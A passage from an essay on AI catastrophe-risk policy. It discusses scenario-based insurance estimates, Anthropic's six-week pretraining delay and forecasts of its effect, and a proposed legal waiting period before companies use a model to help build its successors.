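The paper sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves catastrophes from the third group to the second. Suppose underwriters give one scenario a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and an average loss of $200 billion. That scenario adds $200 million to the expected yearly loss, whereas an analyst who relied only on past events would add nothing. Under the paper's assumptions, the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone.

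Keeping the scenario writers apart from the underwriters is sensible, because writers may come to believe their own stories. The separation does not fully solve the problem of vivid detail, because the underwriters also read the stories, which Carpenter and colleagues want to be rich in causal detail. As a safeguard, underwriters could estimate the chance of a broad class of disaster before reading any scenarios, then check that the scenarios' probabilities do not add up to more than that estimate. Underwriters also owe much of their skill to claims records, which do not exist for AI catastrophe. The case for the scheme so far consists of a mathematical model and an analogy, and its proposers accept that it cannot eliminate the deep uncertainty about AI.

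Whoever makes the final decision also has to understand the analysis. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose requiring decision makers to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument that a system is safe. They designed tests of this for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on real decision makers.

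### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, as a precaution. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the main reasons were to improve alignment and better protect the model from theft (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

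The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a much smaller effect on the pace of AI. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

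Anthropic wanted the time for safety work, so the delay's value depends on how much that work reduces the risk, not on the length of two or three days. The 820-lives calculation gives a rough standard. If useful capabilities also arrive two and a half days later, and AI would save 100,000 lives a year, the delay leads to about 680 deaths and is worthwhile if the safety work cuts the risk by at least just under one in a million. If AI would save 10 million lives a year, the work has to cut the risk by about 84 in a million, or 1 in 12,000. A serious improvement in security might well do that, but nobody has measured what the six weeks will achieve.

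Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. If Anthropic did give something up, the decision is evidence against the strictest version of the racing argument, in which no developer slows down alone. The evidence is weak, because a company that thinks it has a comfortable lead loses little from a short delay.

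A rule for all companies would deal with the race more directly. Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much more capable model to help improve its successors. Lifland reports that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version, which would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout the period of fastest progress.

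Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei compares independent monitors at AI companies to bank regulators, but Karpf objects that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. A waiting period would also need serious penalties, since a company that expects its rivals to ignore the rule without punishment has the same reason to race as before.
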